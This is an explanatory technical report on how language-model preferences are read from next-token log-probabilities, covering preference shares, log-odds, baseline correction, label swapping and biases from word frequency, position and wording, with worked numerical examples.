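# Confounds in Measuring Model Preferences from Token Log-Probabilities

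## How a preference is read from next-token probabilities

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To measure a model's preference, researchers ask it a question with two possible answers and compare the probabilities of the words that could begin its reply, without waiting for the reply itself. If "continue" is more likely than "stop", they infer that the model prefers to continue. The method is convenient, but the two probabilities can also differ for reasons unrelated to continuing or stopping.

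### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. In most models, "stop", "Stop" and "stop" with a space in front are different tokens, each with its own probability.

Given a text, the model first computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, its logit. Logits can be any size and have no meaning on their own. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. If z(i) is the logit of token i, then

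P(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, their sum is 23.80, and the probabilities come out at 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Adding 5 to all three logits would change nothing, because the extra factor cancels.

Software usually reports the natural logarithm of each probability, called the log-probability. In the toy case, the log-probabilities are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. The first two differ by 2, as their logits did. The differences always match because log P(i) equals z(i) minus a term that is the same for every token. Some authors therefore describe the same comparison in terms of logits and others in terms of log-probabilities.

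Anyone who can run a model on their own machine can get log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary, at every position of the text, from a single call of the model (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*). Many companies' programming interfaces return no log-probabilities, and others return only those of the k most probable tokens, a restriction known as top-k truncation. When Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran their experiments for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, OpenAI's interface returned 100 tokens and AI21 Labs' returned 10. The probability of a token missing from such a list is unknown rather than zero.

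### From a question to a ratio

The measurement begins with a prompt, the text that the model receives. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a template that describes two states of the world as Option A and Option B, asks which the model would prefer, and requests a reply of only "A" or "B". Many later studies use similar templates. Other researchers replace the letters with words that state the choice, such as "continue" or "stop".

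Next the researcher reads the distribution at the answer position, where the first token of the reply would go. A first-token readout takes the probabilities at this one position as the model's answer, without letting the model write a reply. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, its first token belongs to the reasoning instead. Mohammadi (2026), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, therefore switched reasoning off in three of his four models. In the fourth, he set reasoning to its lowest strength and placed a fixed opening before the answer, so that the first generated token was the answer.

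The researcher then has to judge which tokens count for the first option and which for the second. These are the classified tokens, and the rest of the vocabulary is unclassified. Each set may hold only one token if the options are labeled with letters, but word answers need larger sets because one answer can take several forms, such as "stop", "Stop" and "quit". In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate patients' risk of developing diabetes as high or low. They grouped single-token variants of HIGH into one family and those of LOW into another, to allow for capitalization and the way a model splits words, and added up the probabilities within each family. Some answers fit neither option. Santurkar and colleagues used many survey questions that offer a "Refused" option, which they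 left out of the main distribution and measured separately.

Suppose a model in the middle of a long task is asked whether it would rather continue or stop. At the answer position, "continue" has a probability of 0.20, "Continue" 0.07 and "proceed" 0.03, while "stop" has 0.12, "Stop" 0.05 and "quit" 0.03. The first three probabilities sum to a = 0.30 and the last three to b = 0.20. A researcher who starts from log-probabilities must exponentiate them before summing. The other half of the probability lies on tokens assigned to neither side, perhaps including "I" with 0.25, which could begin a sentence in favour of either. These invented figures will serve as the running example.

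| Quantity | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the "continue" set | a | 0.30 |
| Probability of the "stop" set | b | 0.20 |
| Classified mass | m = a + b | 0.50 |
| Preference share | a / (a + b) | 0.60 |
| Preference log-odds | ln(a / b) | 0.41 |
| Plain difference | a − b | 0.10 |

The preference share, s, is the first set's probability divided by the combined probability of both sets, m. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two sets are equally likely. The preference log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), express the same information on an unbounded scale, where zero means the sets are equally likely. When each set contains a single token, the log-odds equal the difference between the two tokens' logits. The plain difference between the sets' probabilities equals m(2s − 1), here 0.50 × 0.20, so it depends on both their combined probability and how that probability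 is divided between them.

The result depends on which tokens the researcher includes in each set. If the researcher had counted only "continue" and "stop" in lower case, the same distribution would have given a share of 0.625 and log-odds of 0.51.

Other papers use different names for these quantities. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) calls the log-odds between two answer labels a logit margin. Mohammadi's paper calls the table's classified mass "coverage", while *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) calls it a "completeness index" and treats it as a test of whether a model stays within the options it was offered. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the total probability of two opposed answers as a measure of "utility", meaning the ability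 to produce a valid answer at all. In most other papers on this subject, utility means how much a model values an outcome.

### Why researchers read probabilities instead of replies

The alternative to reading next-token probabilities is to sample many answers from the model and count them. Jaipersaud and Creager call these two approaches the logit view and the sampling view. Under the sampling view, the model gives open-ended replies, and another language model judges whether each reply fits one resolution, the other, or neither. The logit view needs no judge or repeated sampling.

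This measure is also graded. A program that always picks the most probable token can give the same one-word reply whether the share is 0.51 or 0.99. In the running example, it would not give that reply at all, because the most probable token is "I".

Reading a preference from token probabilities can take far less computation than counting replies. To estimate a share of 0.60 by counting, with a standard error of 0.01, a researcher needs about 2,400 classified replies (0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01²). If half of the probability is on unclassified tokens, the researcher must draw about 4,800 first tokens, while a readout needs one pass through the model. To measure how much each of ten small wording changes and one price change contributed to a choice between two flights, Mohammadi scored all 2,048 combinations this way. At 2,400 classified replies per combination, counting would have required nearly five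 million replies.

The third advantage is repeatability. The distribution is a fixed function of the exact text of the prompt, so the same prompt should give the same number each time. In practice, the log-odds for one of Mohammadi's models, Qwen 3.8 27B, moved by up to 0.25 depending on which other prompts were in the same batch, which is more than half of the 0.41 in the running example. His other three models showed no such effect. Repeatability also has limited value here because, as Mohammadi points out, repeating an unchanged question can never reveal that the answer depends on how the question is worded.

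Reading a preference from the probabilities of two answer labels excludes replies that choose neither. If a model would have proposed a compromise or changed the subject, the method still splits its preference between the two options. When a model's interface withholds log-probabilities, researchers have to sample replies and count the choices instead.

### Where the measure is in use

In an early application to opinion research, Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys. They converted each model's probabilities for the answer letters into an opinion distribution and compared it with the answers of 60 US demographic groups.

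In a second line of work, researchers have models choose between outcomes and look for consistent patterns in the choices. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 500 described outcomes and 23 models, fitting a utility scale to each model's choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats this with seven newer models, and the fitted scales predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. Buchanan and Foster apply the approach to investment by having models choose among assets that differ in expected return and risk.

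In marketing and economics, models stand in for human respondents, and Mohammadi's flights, hotels and smartphones come from that setting.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. In tests of steering, the log-odds measure how far the vector has pushed the model towards a target. Xu and colleagues track the log-odds and the total probability of the answer pair separately as they increase the steering strength.

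Researchers in model welfare, who study whether AI systems have interests that deserve consideration, ask models almost the same question as the running example. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025), the experimenters interrupt a conversation to ask the model whether it would like to continue or leave. They also ask with the options reversed, because the order can have a significant effect. Tagliabue (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compares the preferences models state with what they choose in a virtual environment.

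Some of these studies don't use probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues count "A" and "B" replies, and the two welfare studies examine what models write and do. They belong here because they also measure a choice between two options, and because a bias towards one word or position distorts a count of replies just as it distorts a probability.

### What would count as a preference

In this report, a preference is a stable tendency to choose that follows the content of an option even when the words, labels and format of the question change. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), an experiment with 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose, similarly treats preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. The definition used here can be tested and makes no claim about feeling. Santurkar and colleagues are similarly cautious. They refer to a model's "opinions" for brevity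 and regard them as reflections of the people who shaped the model.

The second half of the definition can be checked by swapping the option letters. Suppose the question presents continuing as Option A and stopping as Option B, and "A" has a 0.60 share of the probability. If the tendency follows the content, "B" should have the 0.60 share after the swap. If "A" keeps it, the model favours the letter. Buchanan and Foster include a similar test, which requires labels for the same alternative to be equally probable. Liu and colleagues require a model's output to stay the same when the question is paraphrased, and they attribute any failure to the wording rather than to a weighing of drawbacks.

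Someone still has to judge which changes leave the content alone, because no formula can decide that. Replacing a comma with a semicolon surely leaves it alone, but writing that a flight "costs only $200" arguably changes it, so Mohammadi asks researchers to declare in advance which edits merely present the options and which are meant to alter the choice. Replacing "stop" with "quit" is a doubtful case, because quitting can suggest giving up.

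In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, the order of a model's preferences was more stable than their strength. The models ranked assets consistently and avoided plainly inferior ones, but moving an option within the menu or adding an irrelevant third asset could change how strongly a model favoured one asset over another. These changes affected its choices only when it was nearly indifferent. A log-odds value of 0.41 is fairly close to indifference.

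As a first approximation, the 0.41 is the sum of three parts: the content of the two options, a lexical prior (the advantage a word has whatever the options mean), and the effect of labels, order and layout. This is a simplification, because the parts may interact. Even if labels, order and layout have no effect, the 0.41 is ambiguous, because the readout does not record content and the lexical prior separately. If the "continue" words have no advantage of their own, the whole 0.41 reflects content. If their advantage is 0.41, content contributes nothing, and if it is 0.70, content favours stopping by 0.29. All three cases give the same share of 0.60. The unclassified half of the distribution and anything hidden by a truncated list add further uncertainty.

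## Three views of what the ratio measures

Researchers disagree about what a share of 0.60 measures. Some treat it as the model's choice between the permitted replies. Others think it means little until they know what share the same words receive when the question has no content. A third group doubts that token probabilities can stand for a preference unless the same preference appears in what the model writes and does. These positions have no established names, so this report calls them the "conditional-choice", "baseline" and "convergence" views. A researcher can accept parts of more than one.

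### The conditional-choice view

Mohammadi gives the clearest statement of this view in the measurement appendix to the 2026 revision of his paper. His prompts ask for "A" or "B", and he defines the share of "A" as the probability the model would give "A" if the two letters were its only possible replies. He writes that a low classified mass "does not invalidate the conditional definition".

If the software blocks every token outside the two sets, the softmax divides the same exponentials by a smaller sum. The probabilities a and b become a / (a + b) and b / (a + b), and their ratio stays the same. So the preference share equals the probability that the restricted model would pick the first set. Mohammadi checked this by running his four models with the restriction. In three of them, the log-odds with and without it agreed to within a millionth. In Qwen 3.8 27B they differed by up to 0.31,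 which he treats as a limit on the precision of the scoring software.

Researchers also commonly restrict the replies people can give. A choice experiment might offer a respondent two flights and record which one they pick, and researchers keep the answer even though the respondent might have preferred a train. With early language models, researchers often had no alternative. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that researchers could not interpret their free text and instead ranked the probabilities of the available options.

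Mohammadi claims only what his definition supports. His experiment does not observe longer answers that could begin with a token outside the two sets, and he does not claim that the result would carry over to a free-form reply. He also does not equate the conditional choice with a preference, and his definition does not explain why the ratio has the value it has.

### The baseline view

This view grew out of work on multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including "Bathtub", which is not on the list. Because "Bathtub" is more common, it takes probability that "Whirlpool bath" needs to outscore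 the other options. The paper concludes that direct probability "is not an adequate zero-shot scoring function", meaning one used when the prompt contains no worked examples.

Another of their examples is closer to preference measurement. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the first option is instead written as "U.S. of A.", which refers to the same country, "Canada" gets the higher probability.

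To test whether competition between strings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the order of scoring. In the usual order, possible explanations are scored as continuations of "The bar closed because". GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first roughly 55 times as likely although the two mean almost the same. In the reversed order, the researchers put each explanation first and scored the statement that the bar closed. That statement received about −12 in both cases, so the wording of the explanations no longer made a difference when there was only one string to score.

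Their remedy is to compare an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short prompt that omits the question. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) takes a similar approach to classification, replacing a film review with "N/A" and asking the model for the sentiment. Because there is no review to judge, the paper attributes any lean towards "positive" or "negative" to bias. It compares the correction to zeroing a measuring device.

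On this view, a raw preference share includes an uncorrected offset from the lexical prior. The argument is strong wherever that prior could be as large as the effect under study, as it could in the running example.

The 2021 evidence only partly applies to preferences, however. Multiple-choice tests have correct answers, so Holtzman and colleagues could show that their correction helped. At every model size they tried, it gave the best or joint best accuracy on at least 62.5% of the datasets. A model's preference for continuing or stopping has no answer key, so a researcher who subtracts a baseline from it needs some other reason to believe that the corrected number is better.

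### The convergence view

Under the convergence view, separate measures should agree. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token readouts with the same models' written answers. Models trained for conversation may begin with "Sure", or decline to answer a sensitive question. The readout still ranks the option letters at the first position, even if the model was unlikely to produce any of them there. In one model, the readout and the written answer disagreed on more than 60% of opinion questions. *My Answer is C* recommends inspecting the text directly, since that is what users see.

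Other researchers also want different instruments to agree. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, concludes that a preference obtained from one instrument "carries little information about what a second instrument would report". *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses a standard from the economics of stated preferences called convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same thing agree. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with human ratings of how they respond to other prompts.

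This position fits closely with the definition of a preference as a stable tendency to choose. A tendency that appears only at one token position and in one format is not stable in that sense, even if researchers can measure it precisely.

Agreement between measures is informative only if they could have disagreed. *Validity Without Ground Truth* calls its own comparison a weak test because the several estimators that agreed all used the same raw data. Similarly, two prompts could agree only because both list "continue" first.

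### Estimating text and predicting a response

In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that token probabilities and explicit answers should often differ. They distinguish two tasks that a language model can perform.

In distribution estimation, the model learns how often each continuation occurs in a body of text. If 70% of writers finish a sentence with a certain word, an ideal estimator gives that word a probability of 0.70. In response prediction, the model returns one answer, which is scored on its own. Always giving the likeliest answer maximizes the chance of being right, so an ideal predictor gives that answer a probability of 1.

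Wagner and Abend's main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues a text about the toss may give "heads" a probability above 0.60, because models generally tend to write "heads". A model that tries to predict the toss correctly should always answer "heads". To get 0.60, the user should ask the model for the probability itself, which they call second-order prediction.

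In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to estimate the distribution of a large body of text. Developers then train it on selected helpful responses, and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards individual responses. The reward alone would favour putting all the probability on the best response, but developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier distribution. A chat model's first-token probabilities may therefore reflect both common usage and training towards good answers.

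The paper makes the argument formal for an agent that must predict an outcome it has not seen. The agent has a belief b about the outcome and some rule f for turning that belief into an answer. The probability of answer y is then

P(y | prompt) = Σ P(f | prompt) × P(f(b) = y),

where the sum runs over the possible rules. For this to equal the true probability of the event, the belief has to be correct and the rule has to choose answers in proportion to it. An agent that wants to be accurate has no reason to choose in proportion, since it does better by always naming the likeliest outcome. When other researchers find that a model's token probabilities exceed its rate of correct answers, they often call it poor calibration. Wagner and Abend call that diagnosis "a category error", because the two numbers were never supposed to match.

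The conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method", while the May 2026 abstract calls it "a theoretically sound method". The softer wording fits the evidence better. Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, which they regard as a weakness of current models that further training could reduce. However, they cite research that found these stated probabilities better than estimates from token probabilities.

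Unlike the probability of an event, a preference has no true frequency for a model to match. But the difference between reproducing what people write and committing to the better answer still matters when measuring how strongly a model prefers something. A model that slightly favours continuing might give that answer a probability of 0.60 if it reproduces what people tend to write in that situation, and close to 1 if it has learned to commit to the better answer. The log-odds could then measure decisiveness as much as strength of preference, and subtracting a baseline would not separate the two.

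The same reasoning complicates the convergence view. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with its probability when the prompt asks which word is most likely to follow. They expected an ideal model to give the same probabilities in both cases. Wagner and Abend reply that the first prompt calls for estimation and the second for prediction, so a gap does not indicate a defect. A token ratio and a written answer might likewise differ because they measure different things, which would still be a problem for anyone who uses one in place of the other.

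### One reading, three conclusions

If the share in the running example stays at 0.60 but the classified mass falls from 0.50 to 0.05, the "continue" set has a probability of 0.03 and the "stop" set 0.02. In 1,000 sampled replies, about 30 would begin with a "continue" token, 20 with a "stop" token and 950 with something else.

On the conditional-choice view, the result has not changed, because the model would still choose to continue 60% of the time if it had to answer from the two sets. The researcher would report the low mass alongside the share. Such a case is realistic. The classified mass for Gemma 4 12B, one of the models Mohammadi tested, fell as low as 0.054, although its median was above 0.999.

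A researcher who holds the baseline view would try a neutral prompt, without the question's content, before drawing a conclusion. If stopping has a share of 0.75 on that prompt, the baseline log-odds are 1.10, and the question has raised the log-odds of stopping by 0.69. The researcher would also want to know whether the remaining 0.95 of the probability includes other ways to express the same answers, such as "keep going".

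Under the convergence view, the reading provides almost no evidence of a preference until someone has looked at the other 950 replies. If 285 of them favour continuing and 665 favour stopping, the model favours continuing in only 315 of 1,000 replies, and the 60% describes an unrepresentative group of 50. Even if the full replies agreed with the readout, the researcher would still want to check the result with a different instrument.

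The conditional share of 0.60 is correct in all of these cases, but it measures something narrower than most readers will assume when they read in a paper that a model prefers to continue.

### Where the views part

The three conclusions differ because of four more specific disagreements. One is whether a baseline can be subtracted. Subtraction requires a prompt that removes the question's content without changing the lexical prior. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that "N/A" can favour certain labels, and *Batch Calibration* (2023) warns that content-free inputs "can be inappropriate prior estimators" for some tasks. Both papers still favour correcting the probabilities but disagree with earlier work about how to find the correction. Newer methods include *RBCorr* (2026).

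They also disagree about whether missing mass matters. Mohammadi's definition holds at any classified mass above zero, whereas Buchanan and Foster use the classified mass to test whether a model stays within the options it was offered. Leaving out the unclassified tokens does not distort the share if they are only polite openings before an "A" or a "B" and those later answers divide in the same proportion as the classified mass. If they begin refusals or compromises, the share leaves out part of the model's answer.

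A third dispute concerns the scoring rule, the step that turns probabilities into a number. Researchers can add up the probabilities of several tokens, average the log-probabilities over a longer answer, or compare only the option labels. This choice is a technical detail only if the alternatives measure the same thing. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that two common methods, surprisal (the negative log-probability of a text) and forced choice, "read different things off the same item". In experiments by Holtzman and colleagues, the baseline correction did not consistently do best on three datasets, and a different scoring rule did best on each.

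Finally, the first token may not stand for the answer. When a model replies with a single letter, as the prompt asks, the first token is the whole answer, and the three views differ little on this point. When the reply begins with "I" or "Sure", the choice comes later, and the letter probabilities at the first position may not predict it. Wang and colleagues still found mismatches when they told models to start their answer with a single letter, so a stricter instruction does not always solve the problem.

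## Do word frequency, labels and wording explain the ratio?

Word frequency, labels and wording can each move the log-odds by more than the 0.41 in the running example. A researcher has to estimate and remove their effects to find out what the options themselves contribute. The usual methods assume that these effects are additive, which is a reasonable starting point but sometimes wrong.

### The log-odds as a sum

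On that assumption,

ln(a / b) = C + P + H + W.

C is the contribution of the options' content, P is the lexical prior, H is any bias towards a label or a position, and W is the effect of the remaining wording and layout. A positive term favours the first set. Log-odds suit a sum because raising one token's logit by 0.5 adds 0.5 to its log-odds against any other token, however likely the two were before. On the probability scale, the same increase would raise a share of 0.50 to 0.62, but a share of 0.95 only to 0.97.

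The lexical prior matters most when the answers are words. Common words have an advantage, and so does the answer with the longer word list. Suppose that on a prompt without content every classified token is equally likely. If the researcher has listed six tokens for "continue" and three for "stop", the log-odds are ln(6/3) = 0.69. In practice, the effect of extra tokens depends on their total probability. Adding "end", with a probability of 0.05, to the "stop" set would cut the running example's log-odds from 0.41 to 0.18. Adding ten tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each would only cut them to 0.40.

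Short tokens that begin many words create a similar offset. If a model's vocabulary has no single token for "proceed", the model might write it as "pro" followed by "ceed". The token "pro" then carries the probability of every reply that starts with it, perhaps including "probably" and "provided". If "pro" has a probability of 0.08, of which only 0.03 leads to "proceed", a researcher who counts the whole 0.08 toward continuing gets log-odds of 0.56 instead of 0.41. Multiplying the probability of "pro" by the probability that "ceed" follows it (0.375 here) corrects the error, but takes another pass through the model. The problem arises only if the model splits the word. If "proceed" is a single token, training puts the probability on that token instead of on "pro".

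With lettered options, the answer tokens are letters instead of the options' names. H can then include any advantage "A" has as a common word, a frequent test answer or the label of the first option. W covers what remains, such as the phrasing of the question, the answer instruction, punctuation and blank lines. A change in wording that raises the probabilities of both sets by the same factor doesn't change the log-odds.

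A single reading gives one equation with four unknowns, so every correction needs more readings from altered prompts and assumes that some of the terms stay the same when the prompt changes.

### Subtracting a neutral baseline

Holtzman and colleagues designed their correction for cases like the whirlpool bath, a rare name for a right answer that loses probability to "Bathtub", a commoner name missing from the list of options. They call this surface form competition. Their score for an answer is

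ln P(answer | question) − ln P(answer | neutral prompt).

Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0006 after the question and "Puddle" has 0.002. "Puddle" wins on raw probability. After a neutral prompt, the two have probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.0001. The question has made "Whirlpool bath" 600 times as likely and "Puddle" only 20 times as likely, so the corrected scores are 6.4 and 3.0, and the sensible answer wins. (The probabilities are invented.)

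By Bayes' theorem, the corrected score P(y | x) / P(y) for an answer y to a question x equals P(x | y) / P(x). The question is the same for every option, so P(x) doesn't affect the ranking, and the corrected score ranks the options by how likely each one makes the question. This is why scoring in reverse order removed the difference between "3 AM" and "3:30AM" in the example of the closed bar.

The derivation requires P(y), the answer's probability with no context. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of P(y) varied wildly because the models had not learned to produce isolated excerpts. They instead used the answer's probability after a short cue from the task, such as "because" for questions about causes and "? the answer is:" for general questions.

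For two sets of tokens, the correction subtracts the log-odds on the neutral prompt, ln(a₀ / b₀), from the log-odds on the real prompt. C is zero on the neutral prompt, so the log-odds there are P + H + W. The subtraction therefore leaves C, provided P, H and W are the same in both prompts.

*Calibrate Before Use* gives nearly the same formula for a fixed set of labels. Its method, contextual calibration, adjusts the probabilities so that all labels are equally likely on a content-free input. The simplest adjustment divides each label's probability by its probability on that input, which for two labels again subtracts ln(a₀ / b₀) from their log ratio. The method also aims to remove bias toward labels that appear often in a prompt's worked examples or near the prompt's end. In a news-topic classification test, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% without worked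 examples, and from 61.0% to 85.9% with four.

The results of Holtzman and colleagues for the same model are more mixed. Their experiments include a score that uses only the neutral prompt and so never takes the question into account:

| Test | Neutral prompt only | Raw probability | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 10.6% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
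| ARC Easy (school science) | 36.2% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (story endings) | 43.5% | 57.6% | 53.5% |

A random guess among OpenBookQA's four options would be right 25% of the time. The options to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability before seeing the question were right much less often, so subtracting this baseline improved accuracy a great deal. In HellaSwag, which also has four options, the endings with the highest baseline probability were right 43.5% of the time. Subtracting the baseline lowered accuracy there, possibly because the baseline contained real information about the answer. The same could happen when measuring a preference. If a model gives "continue" a high probability on a neutral prompt because it favours continuing in most situations, subtracting the baseline removes part of the tendency the researcher wanted to measure.

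### When the baseline is wrong

A prompt meant to be neutral can introduce its own bias on some tasks. *Batch Calibration* describes this failure on a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the model leans towards saying that they match, apparently because the two texts are identical. Replacing the question with random words, as in "that What old rubisco's the did Which?", failed on this task too. A preference question also has two slots, one for each option, so filling both with "N/A" may have a similar effect.

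In the running example, a neutral prompt with a baseline of 0.10 would leave a content term of 0.31 in favour of continuing, while a baseline of 0.70 would reverse the content term's sign. A researcher who tried only one neutral prompt could therefore report either preference, depending on which prompt they chose.

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) kept the neutral prompt much closer to the real one. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model coded words to decipher, then estimated its prior with almost the same prompt, except that they told the model to guess the answer before it received the coded word. The nearest equivalent in the running example would be to ask the model whether it wants to continue before telling it what the task is.

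Even with a good estimate of the prior, we still have to decide how much of it to subtract. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) compared models' probabilities for 1,450 English sentences with people's acceptability ratings. A standard formula subtracts the full log-probability that the words would have based on their frequency alone. Tjuatja and colleagues multiplied that term by a weight, β, fitted to the human ratings. The best value was below 1 for every model, so full subtraction overcorrects. Larger models needed a smaller adjustment because they were better at predicting rare words from context, but all of them still needed some.

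The fitted weights don't carry over to preferences, because a neutral-prompt baseline isn't the same as word frequency and an acceptable sentence isn't a preferred option. But a researcher still has to choose β, the fraction of the baseline to subtract. In the running example, the baseline is 0.70, so the corrected value is 0.41 − 0.70β. Subtracting the full baseline gives −0.29, subtracting half gives 0.06, and the sign changes at a β of about 0.59. Without an equivalent of the human ratings, the researcher cannot tell which β is right.

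Subtraction also fails if the size of the lexical prior depends on the content. Suppose the "continue" words have a log-odds advantage of 1.0 in a content-free prompt, but only 0.2 in a prompt that describes a real task. If the content favours continuing by 0.5, the raw log-odds are 0.7. Subtracting the baseline of 1.0 gives −0.3, which has the wrong sign and is further from the true value of 0.5 than the uncorrected figure.

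Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that such interactions occur. When Llama 3 deciphered "jogjefm", it worked out all seven letters of "infidel" correctly, but then began its answer with the likelier token "in" instead of "inf" and wrote "infield". When counting repeated letters, it did well on multiples of ten but got most other numbers wrong every time. The prior had little influence on multiplying three-digit numbers, since all the possible answers are rare in text. An instruction not to rely on prior knowledge considerably improved accuracy on some of the affected tasks. So the bias toward common answers depends on the task and the wording, but a single subtraction treats it as constant.

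### Swapping the labels

Lettered options avoid part of this difficulty, because the researcher can swap the options' letters. Suppose a model chooses between X and Y, and the log-odds of "A" over "B" are 1.4 when X is under "A" and 0.6 when X is under "B". The model chooses "A" both times, so counting its most probable answers would show one choice for each option.

The log-odds say more. Let C be the content advantage of X and H the advantage of "A". In the first version both favour "A", and in the second the content favours "B":

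H + C = 1.4
H − C = 0.6

Adding the equations gives H = 1.0, and subtracting them gives C = 0.4. The model prefers X by 0.4 in log-odds, but a label habit 2.5 times as large hides this preference.

H combines the effect of the letter "A" with the effect of being listed first, because "A" always labels the first option. Printing the option labelled "B" above the one labelled "A" in half of the prompts would separate the two effects. Two unknowns can also always be fitted exactly to two readings, so the calculation cannot be used to detect whether the label habit changed when the options moved. The swap does not help with answers such as "continue" and "stop", because neither word can stand for the other option, although a researcher can still reverse the order in which the question mentions them.

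Averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities. Average log-odds of 0.4 correspond to a share of 0.60 for X. In the two versions above, X's shares are 0.80 and 0.35, which average 0.58. If the label habit were 3.0 instead of 1.0, X's shares would be 0.97 and 0.07, which average 0.52. The strong label habit brings the average share close to 0.50, the value for indifference, even though the content term is still 0.4.

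*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) put questions from the American Community Survey to models and measured the entropy of their answers, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one answer and 1 means all answers are equally likely. With the answer options in their original order, entropy differed between questions and rose with model size. The researchers then randomized the order, as is common in surveys of people, and averaged the answers over the different orders. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, entropy was now close to 1 for every question and model size. The paper attributes the earlier differences mainly to biases such as a tendency to answer "A".

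The apparent opinions disappeared after the adjustment. But the adjustment averages probabilities over random orders, and a strong enough bias toward answering "A" makes that average nearly uniform even if a modest content effect remains in the log-odds. The result shows that content had little influence on the answers these base models would give, but the content term may still have been nonzero.

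### Colours, names and numbers

Most preference questions have no correct ratio to compare with the measured one. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by stating the ratio in the prompt. In one example, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to complete the sentence with the colour he grabbed. Red should have a probability of 0.502, but GPT-4o gave it 0.997, so the log-odds were about 5.8 instead of 0.01.

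They tested twelve models on 165,000 problems of this type, using every ordered pair of eleven colours, and added up the probabilities of variants such as "red" and "Red". They also wrote problems about trees, occupations and other pairs. Always giving the more likely option a probability of 0.70 came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the models did. Newer models have since replaced all twelve.

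Wagner and Abend's distinction between estimating and predicting offers a partial defence of GPT-4o, because a model trying to name the colour correctly should answer "red" every time, even if red leads by only one marble. But that doesn't explain why colour and order mattered. When the prompt mentioned white first, GPT-4o mini tended to choose the more numerous colour, but when white came second, it tended to choose the non-white colour whatever the numbers. Neither an estimator nor a predictor should behave this way. The effects of colour and order also don't simply add up, since the influence of the word "white" depended on its position.

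Even how often the numbers appear in ordinary text was related to the results. Lovering and colleagues estimated these frequencies from a public collection of three trillion tokens. In base models, the probabilities for the marbles tended to be worse when the two numbers differed more in frequency, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.71. In several chat models the relation was reversed, reaching −0.61 in GPT-4o mini. A frequency correction fitted to one model could therefore make the results worse for another. The numbers were in the prompt, not among the possible answers, so a baseline for the answer words would miss their influence.

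*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied choices with no correct answer. Five models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose between pairs of baby names, fictional cities and numbers. Each category had 200 pairs, and each pair appeared in both orders under 50 wordings of the question, for 20,000 comparisons per category. The researchers recorded sampled choices rather than log-probabilities, but a tendency to favor the option in one position affects both.

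Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two baby names 82% of the time, while the other four models did so between 51% and 57% of the time. GPT-5 Mini showed almost no position bias with names but chose the first of two cities only 39% of the time. A researcher who estimated its position bias from names would have found little to correct and misread its choices between cities.

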